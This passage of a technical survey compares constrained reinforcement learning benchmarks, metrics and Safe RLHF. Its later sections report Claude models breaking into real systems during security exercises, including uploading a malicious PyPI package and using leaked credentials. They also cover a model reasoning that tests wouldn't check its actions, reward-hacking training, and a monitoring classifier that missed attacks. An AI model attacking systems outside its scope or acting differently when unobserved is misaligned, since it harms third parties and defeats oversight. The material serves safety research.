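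A budget can also be so tight that a small error in the agent's estimates makes the problem look impossible. *Efficient Exploration in Average-Reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy, 2024) demonstrates this on a two-state problem with the budget set to the lowest feasible value, 0.5275. The agent has to learn the probability, 0.9, that one of its actions takes it out of the costly state. Whenever its estimate is too low, it calculates that no policy is feasible. An algorithm that ignored the constraint in such cases never learned the true probability and far exceeded the budget. The paper's algorithm explored instead, learned the probability and roughly kept to the budget.

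Such a budget is useful for testing how an algorithm handles apparent infeasibility. A budget well inside the range is better for an ordinary comparison of constrained and unconstrained agents, because a small estimation error is less likely to cause a failure.

### What the agent sees

Grids differ in how much of the map the agent sees. The DeepMind agents see the whole grid, with each cell represented by a number. In SafeLife, a set of much larger grids based on Conway's Game of Life, the agent sees a 25-by-25 area centered on itself.

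Missing information changes the best achievable score as well as the agent's behavior. In one DeepMind grid, the agent chooses between two boxes while the environment predicts its choice from a record of its past choices. The agent can't see this record. Leike and colleagues therefore compare agents that have no memory with the best fixed policy, which is the most such agents could be expected to achieve.

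Designers also differ in how much they tell the agent about costs. Zheng and Ratliff's rover is given a model of how its moves work but has to learn each cell's cost from noisy readings, which it can get only by visiting the cell. Under the standard bound used in their analysis, the rover needs about 185 readings of a cell to estimate its true average cost to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence.

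To stay safe while it learns, the algorithm adds a margin to every cost estimate, so that unfamiliar cells count as dangerous. At first this can make the estimates so high that no policy seems feasible. In practice, the agent follows a cautious starting policy until the estimates improve enough for the calculation to have a solution.

Lindner and colleagues give the agent example policies that keep within the budgets, but not the costs or budgets themselves. Because expected costs are averages, choosing at random between two policies that keep within budget also keeps within budget. The agent can therefore safely use any mixture of the policies it has seen. On the worked grid with a budget of 1, an agent that had seen the detour and the policy that goes straight a third of the time could go straight with any probability from zero to a third. This would keep it within budget, but it would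 never learn to go straight more often.

On random 10-by-10 grids, this method always produced safe policies, and with enough examples it found the best ones. Several comparison methods instead turned the examples into a reward, expressing the unknown limits as penalties. None of them learned safe policies, even when one was given the rewards that the example policies had pursued.

### Five grids compared

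The table compares the constrained grids. "Rooms" refers to the maps that Girstl and colleagues used in 2026.

| Grid | Size | Reward | Cost | Budget | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover (Provodin and colleagues) | 4×4 and 8×8 | −1 per move, 0 on reaching the goal | 1 per step in a risky cell | 0.2 and 0.1 per step | occasional slips |
| Box (Provodin and colleagues) | 4×4 | same | 1 per step while the box is in a corner | 0.2 per step | occasional slips |
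| Safe Gridworld (Parthasarathy and colleagues) | 8×8 | +100 at the goal, −1 per move, −1,000 for leaving | 1 per unsafe square | 0 per episode | wind in eight squares |
| Random grids (Lindner and colleagues) | 10×10 | 0 to 1 at each of 20 goal cells | 0 to 1 at each of 10 limited cells | random | 20% random moves, or none |
| Rooms (Girstl and colleagues) | one to three rooms | +1 at the goal, −0.01 per step | 1 per step in a marked area | 5 per episode | step length varies |

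Comparing a cost budget of 0.2 per step with one of 5 per episode requires knowing the episode length. In a 25-step episode, both allow a total cost of 5.

The other grids from 2025 and 2026 in earlier sections add a battery to manage, a choice of shield, or lava that moves or changes its effect. These additions make the tasks more realistic but the right answer harder to work out by hand.

### A recipe with checks

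A designer who wants to demonstrate that a constraint changes an agent's route can confirm before any training that the map allows it:

1. Write down the map, the moves and their probabilities, the rewards, the costs and the episode limit.
2. Calculate the highest possible return, ignoring cost. Then find the lowest cost among the policies that reach that return. Call this cost C_fast.
3. Calculate the lowest possible cost, ignoring reward. Then find the highest return among the policies with that cost. Call this cost C_safe.
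4. Check that C_safe is below C_fast. If they are equal, some policy has both the highest return and the lowest cost, and the map can't show a conflict.
5. Choose a budget d with

$$C_{\text{safe}} \le d < C_{\text{fast}}$$

6. Calculate the best return within that budget.
7. Train both agents with the same learning rule, observations and number of steps. Test them with exploration switched off.

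The linear program from the previous section can do all these calculations on a small grid. Each of the first two searches has two parts, to break ties. On a map with many shortest routes, a program that only maximizes return may pick one that crosses hazards even when an equally short route avoids them all. The designer would then credit the constraint with a detour that loses no return. A program that only minimizes cost may pick an agent that stands still.

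On the worked grid, the second step gives a return of 46 with a cost of 3, and the third step gives a return of 44 with a cost of 0. A budget of 1 passes the check, and the best return within it is 44⅔. If moves slip 5 percent of the time, the lowest achievable cost is about 0.07, so a budget of 0 fails the check.

Provodin and colleagues also use these calculated returns to assess training results, drawing them as horizontal lines on their graphs for the fast policy, the safe policy and the best policy within budget. On the box grid, two existing algorithms reached the safe line after about 600,000 steps and stayed there, even though the budget allowed a higher return. The new algorithms took a little longer but reached the best policy. The gap between the lines is small, so without them a reader could easily have thought all four algorithms were equally good.

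If the unconstrained agent earns well below the maximum return, it hasn't yet learned its task, so we can infer little about the reward from its route.

### Return, regret and normalized scores

An agent can get a high return by breaking the constraint, so some researchers compare its return with the best return possible within budget. Lindner and colleagues scale returns so that this best value is 1. A score above 1 then means the agent has broken the constraint.

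A score below 1 doesn't mean that an agent has kept to its hazard budget. Suppose an agent on the worked grid bumps into the wall twice and then goes straight. It takes 6 moves and earns 44, the same as an agent that takes the detour. With a budget of 1, both score about 0.99, although the first agent enters three hazards and the second enters none. Lindner and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting violations next to returns.

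Regret measures how much reward the agent has lost during training compared with the best policy within budget. It can also look good when the agent breaks the constraint. In a problem with three states, Zheng and Ratliff trained an agent with a fixed penalty that was slightly too low. Its regret was negative because it went over budget and earned more reward than the best policy within budget would have.

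A single score that combines reward and safety doesn't show why a result is low. With a hidden deduction of 10 points per hazard entry, an agent that goes straight scores 16 on the worked grid, and so does an agent that wanders safely for 34 moves before reaching the goal. Leike and colleagues also plot the visible reward, which distinguishes the two agents because the first has a return of 46 and the second a return of 16.

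Scores for wider damage are harder to interpret. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh) examines the score used in SafeLife, where the agent has to build patterns of living cells without disturbing the green ones already there, though disturbing them doesn't affect its reward. After the episode, the program runs the board for another 1,000 steps and compares it with a board that the agent never touched. It measures how far the green cells have shifted and divides that by the number of green cells on the untouched board.

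An agent scores 0 if it leaves the green cells alone, 1 if it destroys them all, and 4/7 if it destroys four out of seven. The score can exceed 1 if the agent's own cells cause new green cells to grow. Burden and colleagues point out that whether this is worse than destroying every green cell depends on what the cells represent. Dividing by the number of green cells allows comparisons between boards of different sizes, but it makes losing one cell out of two count 25 times as much as losing one out of 50.

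### Cost per episode

Average cost per episode is the natural measure when the budget limits average cost, but the cleaning gridworld showed that it is not enough without the success rate.

The average also hides differences between the policies that training produces, as when the Lagrangian agent switches between the straight route and the detour. Provodin and colleagues tested an algorithm that switches similarly. Their graphs show the average for the mixture of its policies, with a shaded band around it for the variation among the individual policies.

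### Violations during training

The total number of hazard entries indicates how much harm a real robot's learning would have caused, but not when the entries occurred. An agent that entered hazards 100 times early in training and never again has the same total as one that spread 100 entries evenly throughout. A plot of the running total distinguishes the two because it levels off for the first agent and keeps rising for the second.

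Comparisons between agents also depend on whether training time is measured in moves or episodes. If the hazards on the worked grid end the episode, then in 1,000 moves an agent that always steps into the first hazard finishes 1,000 episodes, while an agent that takes the detour finishes about 167.

When the budget is above 0, researchers often add up only the excess over it. Provodin and colleagues define the total violation in their 2024 paper as the expected value of

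$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(0,\; c_t - d)$$

where c_t is the cost of step t and d is the budget per step. Taken literally, this formula counts violations even for a policy that meets the budget exactly. If d is 0.2, each hazard step adds 0.8 and each safe step adds nothing. An agent that spends exactly 20 percent of its steps in hazards therefore adds 0.16 per step on average, forever.

Leaving out the maximum, as the main part of their proof does, creates the opposite problem. Safe steps then cancel out hazardous ones, so an agent that spends its first 100 steps in hazards and the next 400 outside them has a total of 0. A better measure adds up the amounts by which the expected cost of each policy used in training exceeds the budget. Policies that meet the budget add nothing, so they can't offset earlier violations.

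### Which runs count

Reinforcement learning results vary from one random seed to the next, so researchers average over several runs. Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of their 20 runs because A2C was unstable and sometimes stopped exploring too early.

The effect of dropping the worst runs depends on how researchers define "worst". Suppose 15 of 20 agents on the worked grid learn the straight route and 5 learn the detour. The average return is 45.5, with 2.25 hazard entries per episode. If the researchers drop the 5 runs with the lowest return, they remove every safe agent. The average return rises to 46 and hazard entries rise to 3 per episode, which makes the learning method look more dangerous than it was.

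On a robustness problem, dropping the runs with the lowest return biases the results the other way. The agent probably kept drowning in those runs, so the method looks safer without them. Girstl and colleagues dropped the best quarter of runs as well as the worst, which treats both ends alike but can still hide a rare disaster. If 2 of 20 agents learned to enter hazards constantly, either rule could remove both of them.

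The number of runs can also differ between methods. In their 2024 comparison, Provodin and colleagues ran their own algorithm 50 times on the small Mars rover grid but ran two slower algorithms only 10 times, and they excluded those two from the other grids because they took too long. An algorithm that fails in one run out of ten has about a 35 percent chance of having no failures in 10 runs, but only about a 0.5 percent chance of having none in 50. With so few runs, researchers can publish the return and cost of each one.

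## Whether the result carries over to larger agents

Leike and colleagues call their grids "minimal safety checks". They argue that an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is also unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one, where testing is much harder. Passing the checks is only weak evidence that an algorithm will be safe in a larger world, because that world contains hazards and situations that the grid leaves out.

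How well a gridworld failure predicts the behavior of larger agents depends on its cause. If the reward favors crossing the hazard, as on the worked grid, using a larger network or camera input doesn't remove the problem. If the agent failed to learn the task or read the map, the result is weaker evidence that larger agents will fail, because a more capable agent may overcome those difficulties.

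### Simulated robots

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a shared set of tests in which simulated robots move continuously instead of from cell to cell. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used it to compare several constrained algorithms and proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard framework for research on safe exploration.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite and compared PPO with eight constrained methods on 26 single-robot tasks. In six of them, the robot earns more reward by running faster but has a speed limit. In the other 20, it has to reach goals, press buttons, push a box or move in a circle, and certain areas and objects carry a cost.

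PPO, which ignores the cost, exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks, with costs between 1.3 and 38 times the limit. On the speed tasks, PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training, reduced the average cost by 98 percent and the reward by 45 percent.

The navigation results vary much more. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on 14 of the 20 tasks, but on seven of those 14 it earned less than 15 percent of PPO's reward. As in the cleaning gridworld, some of the robots may have stayed within the limit only because they did so little. The loss of reward also depended heavily on the task. The constrained robots kept 77 to 86 percent of PPO's reward when moving in a circle, although two of the five exceeded the limit. None kept more than 22 percent when pressing buttons.

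These percentages compare training runs, and the best possible policies may differ by more or less. On one box-pushing task, a constrained method called RCPO stayed within the limit and earned 5.3 times as much reward as PPO. The best unconstrained policy can't earn less than a constrained one, so PPO had not learned that task well.

Ji and colleagues also found that performance oscillated more on the navigation tasks, where chance plays a larger part, than on the speed tasks. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* tested its emergency controller on a five-by-five grid and on a Safety-Gymnasium task where a car drives to a goal, but the car task used a fixed layout, which removes some of the chance. Success on it is therefore a smaller advance over the grid result than the change of simulator suggests.

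### A first-person world with lava

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built with the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only a small image of what is in front of it, so it has to judge distances and remember what it has passed. Each task has three difficulty levels and is designed so that an agent can always avoid the costs. Tomilin et al. trained each agent for 500 million steps with five random seeds.

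In the task Volcanic Venture, the agent collects items on platforms surrounded by lava. A PPO agent runs in circles collecting items and ignores the lava, because standing on lava doesn't reduce its reward. The agent on the worked grid ignores hazards for the same reason. At the hardest level, the PPO agent's average cost was 348, compared with 49 for an agent that used PID control to set its penalty rate.

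The PID agent first finds a risky policy with a high reward, then stops moving to avoid the penalties, and only later learns to collect items within its budget. Tomilin and colleagues mapped where the agent went during training on another task, Remedy Rush, and saw a similar sequence. Someone who ended training while the agent was standing still could wrongly conclude that the constraint had made the task impossible.

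The final results show how much the loss of reward varies:

| Task and level | PPO reward | PPO cost | PID reward | PID cost | Difference in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden, level 1 | 9.68 | 109.3 | 8.99 | 49.8 | −7% |
| Armament Burden, level 3 | 1.99 | 118.2 | 2.78 | 33.9 | +40% |
| Remedy Rush, level 1 | 50.78 | 52.4 | 38.19 | 4.9 | −25% |
| Remedy Rush, level 3 | 53.16 | 68.3 | 13.51 | 5.1 | −75% |
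| Collateral Damage, level 1 | 78.61 | 41.1 | 43.27 | 5.0 | −45% |
| Collateral Damage, level 3 | 34.86 | 84.4 | 14.51 | 5.0 | −58% |

In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone, and overloading incurs a cost and slows the agent down. Overloading therefore hinders the task, much like a hazard that ends the episode. A good reward-maximizing agent would have a reason to avoid it, but PPO didn't learn to. Tomilin and colleagues describe PPO's rewards as upper bounds in every task, but they report a higher reward than PPO's in Armament Burden.

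Part of the loss at the harder levels also comes from a failure to learn. In a separate experiment, a PID agent that trained only on level 3 of Remedy Rush for 300 million steps had a reward of 6.65. Another that split the same number of steps across the three levels reached 18.82, still with a cost of 4.9. Both agents had the same cost budget, so the budget can't explain the difference.

HASARD also supports the claim that passing an easy test is weak evidence that an agent will pass a harder one. An agent trained with Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to the state, stayed within budget at all three levels of Armament Burden. In the lava task, its cost rose from 62 at level 1 to 247 at level 3. Fixed penalties were just as hard to carry over to harder levels. An agent trained with the cost subtracted from its reward earned 28.21 on level 1 of Remedy Rush, with a cost of 6.75. On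 level 3 it earned 0.01, so it was collecting almost nothing.

The objection that designers build in the result also applies here. They chose tasks where unsafe behavior earns more reward, and Tomilin and colleagues set their default budgets to be challenging. The experiments show that reward and safety still conflict in larger worlds when the reward function creates that conflict, but they can't show how often this happens in ordinary tasks.

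### A harm constraint for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the scores reflect only helpfulness, a detailed answer to a dangerous question can score higher than a refusal. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that RLHF may overemphasize helpfulness and compromise safety.

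*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Annotators ranked responses once for each, and marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

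The researchers wanted to maximize expected reward while keeping the cost of every possible response at or below zero. This is difficult to guarantee, so they constrained the average cost instead. That is the same kind of problem as the worked grid with a budget, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit during training.

When the cost counts hazard entries, a budget of zero bans them. In Safe RLHF, however, harmless responses have negative costs that can offset harmful ones. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 average zero, so they meet a budget of zero even though one is very harmful.

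Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. The share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than the original. But the original had not been trained to maximize helpfulness alone, so the constraint may still have limited how helpful the final model became. The researchers also added new adversarial prompts from the second round onward, so the fall in harmful responses can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

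Their comparison with fixed penalties better isolates the method's effect. They trained models with seven penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) nonetheless returns to a fixed penalty, so the dispute over penalties and multipliers now extends to language models.

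The cost signal is much less reliable than a list of hazard cells. In the third round, the cost model correctly classified about 86 percent of responses as safe or unsafe. Training limits the cost model's estimate of harm, so a response that the model wrongly marks as harmless doesn't count toward the limit.

Later work has mostly changed what the constraint requires or when it applies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee on how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint. Its method, HC-RLHF, adds a high-confidence guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only the average. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and weighs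 reward against cost while the model generates its response.

### Grids and prohibitions in words

Researchers have also tested language models in hazard grids, but a model can fail there for reasons that have little to do with the objective. In Çağatan and Zhao's lava test, GPT-5-mini miscounted columns. That mistake would not matter in a task without a map, so the failure is poor evidence of how the model would treat, for example, an irreversible change to a database.

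*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* rewrites five of DeepMind's gridworlds as office and software tasks with the same reward structure. The box-pushing grid becomes a database migration, where the safe sequence is to back up, alter, verify and deploy, and the hidden hazard is an action that irreversibly replaces the database's structure. The absent supervisor grid becomes a compliance review in which the agent can take advantage of an auditor's absence.

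The agent in that paper can also change its behavior without a change in its reward. After warnings on one grid, it wrote itself a rule to treat dangerous W cells "exactly like a wall". A DQN agent would need many network updates to learn the same behavior.

In other tests, the agent is given the prohibition from the start. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) adapts HazardWorld, a grid where an agent has to collect a ball, a box and a key while avoiding one type of hazard. About 61 percent of the interior cells are hazards, but only about 21 percent are the forbidden type, so the agent has to follow the rule instead of avoiding everything that looks dangerous.

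The designers also place at least one forbidden cell inside the rectangle between each pair of consecutive stops. They say this forces the agent to reason about the rule. It does when the two stops are in a straight line, because the forbidden cell blocks the direct route. But diagonal neighbors have two shortest routes, and one forbidden cell blocks only one of them, so an agent that ignored the rule could still take the other by luck.

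*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) compares its method, SAIL-CaRL, with an agent trained on reward alone and one given a hand-coded constraint. It tests all three before and after a change in the environment. An episode counts as a safe success only if the agent reaches the goal within 50 steps without entering a danger zone, so an agent can't score well by standing still. The researchers also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, and report that it violated no constraints on the grid. They call this a feasibility test, so it provides little evidence about larger models.

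### Knowing a rule and breaking it

A reward-trained grid agent that has never been penalized for crossing a hazard has not learned a rule against it, whereas a language model may be able to state the rule and explain the reasons for it, yet still break it. In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a detailed study of such behavior.

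The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. It had earlier written that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and would not be okay, but then decided that the internet it was using was probably simulated.

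*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first account, came out in July and attributed the attacks mainly to operational failures and to the models' belief that their targets were part of the exercise. The September assessment concludes that the reasoning was biased. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task, the model judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, it had clearly made that judgment in only about 1 percent of its actions.

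The evidence affected what the model wrote more than what it did. With signs of a real system present just before it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent. It still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, the same as without those signs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route to upload the package.

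Rules in the prompt had a stronger effect, but it weakened as the model took more turns. The researchers replayed moments just before harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder came last, and 40 percent of the time when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

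Claude Opus 4.7 responded even more clearly to a prohibition. It had recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69 percent of the time. A notice on the system prohibiting access reduced this to about 23 percent, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Neither message changed a reward. But the model's earlier training may have rewarded it for following instructions, so the prohibition could still have worked through what it learned from past rewards.

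These experiments show limits to what a hazard grid can predict about larger agents. On DeepMind's island grid, A2C ignored its distance to the water because that distance did not affect its objective. A language model can respond to the same kind of information without further training, but its response can depend on the wording, how recently it read the rule, and whether it concludes that the rule applies. A constrained agent can stay within budget on a grid without having to interpret a rule or decide whether it applies.

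Checking each action before it runs, as a shield does, is also harder outside a grid. Anthropic tested a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product. It would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of an internal research model's actions in another incident. That model's attack looked much like an ordinary security exercise. A shield on the worked grid can look up the hazard cells, but this classifier must infer from context whether a system belongs to the exercise.

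### Did reward-only training cause the incidents?

Nobody has shown that the rewards encouraged the biased reasoning. Anthropic looked for its origin and found no single root cause. Milder forms appeared in roughly 2 to 3 percent of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, but they didn't become more common as training went on. If the rewards had directly encouraged it, we would expect it to increase, as hazard entries do on the worked grid.

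The configuration error doesn't fully explain the unauthorized actions either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions there too.

Some evidence suggests that faulty rewards contributed. Among the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, the model argued in 42 percent, the largest group, that the tests would not check what it was doing. This resembles the absent supervisor grid, where the agent crosses the forbidden tile when no fine applies. Anthropic also trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in its rewards. In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, that version attacked an outside system in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight production models did.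 Anthropic suspects that this kind of training is the main reason its models differ in how often they try to leave their test environments, but has not confirmed this.

The closest parallel to the grid experiment is a comparison between two continuations of the same training run. One became the released Mythos 5. The other included more tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and on those tasks it rewarded the model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8. Anthropic now calls its decision to leave such tasks out of Mythos 5's training a mistake. The experiment shows that rewarding a model for stopping can reduce biased reasoning, though the model with the extra tasks still showed some. However, the experiment improved the reward rather than adding a budget,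 so it did not test whether a budget would have the same effect.
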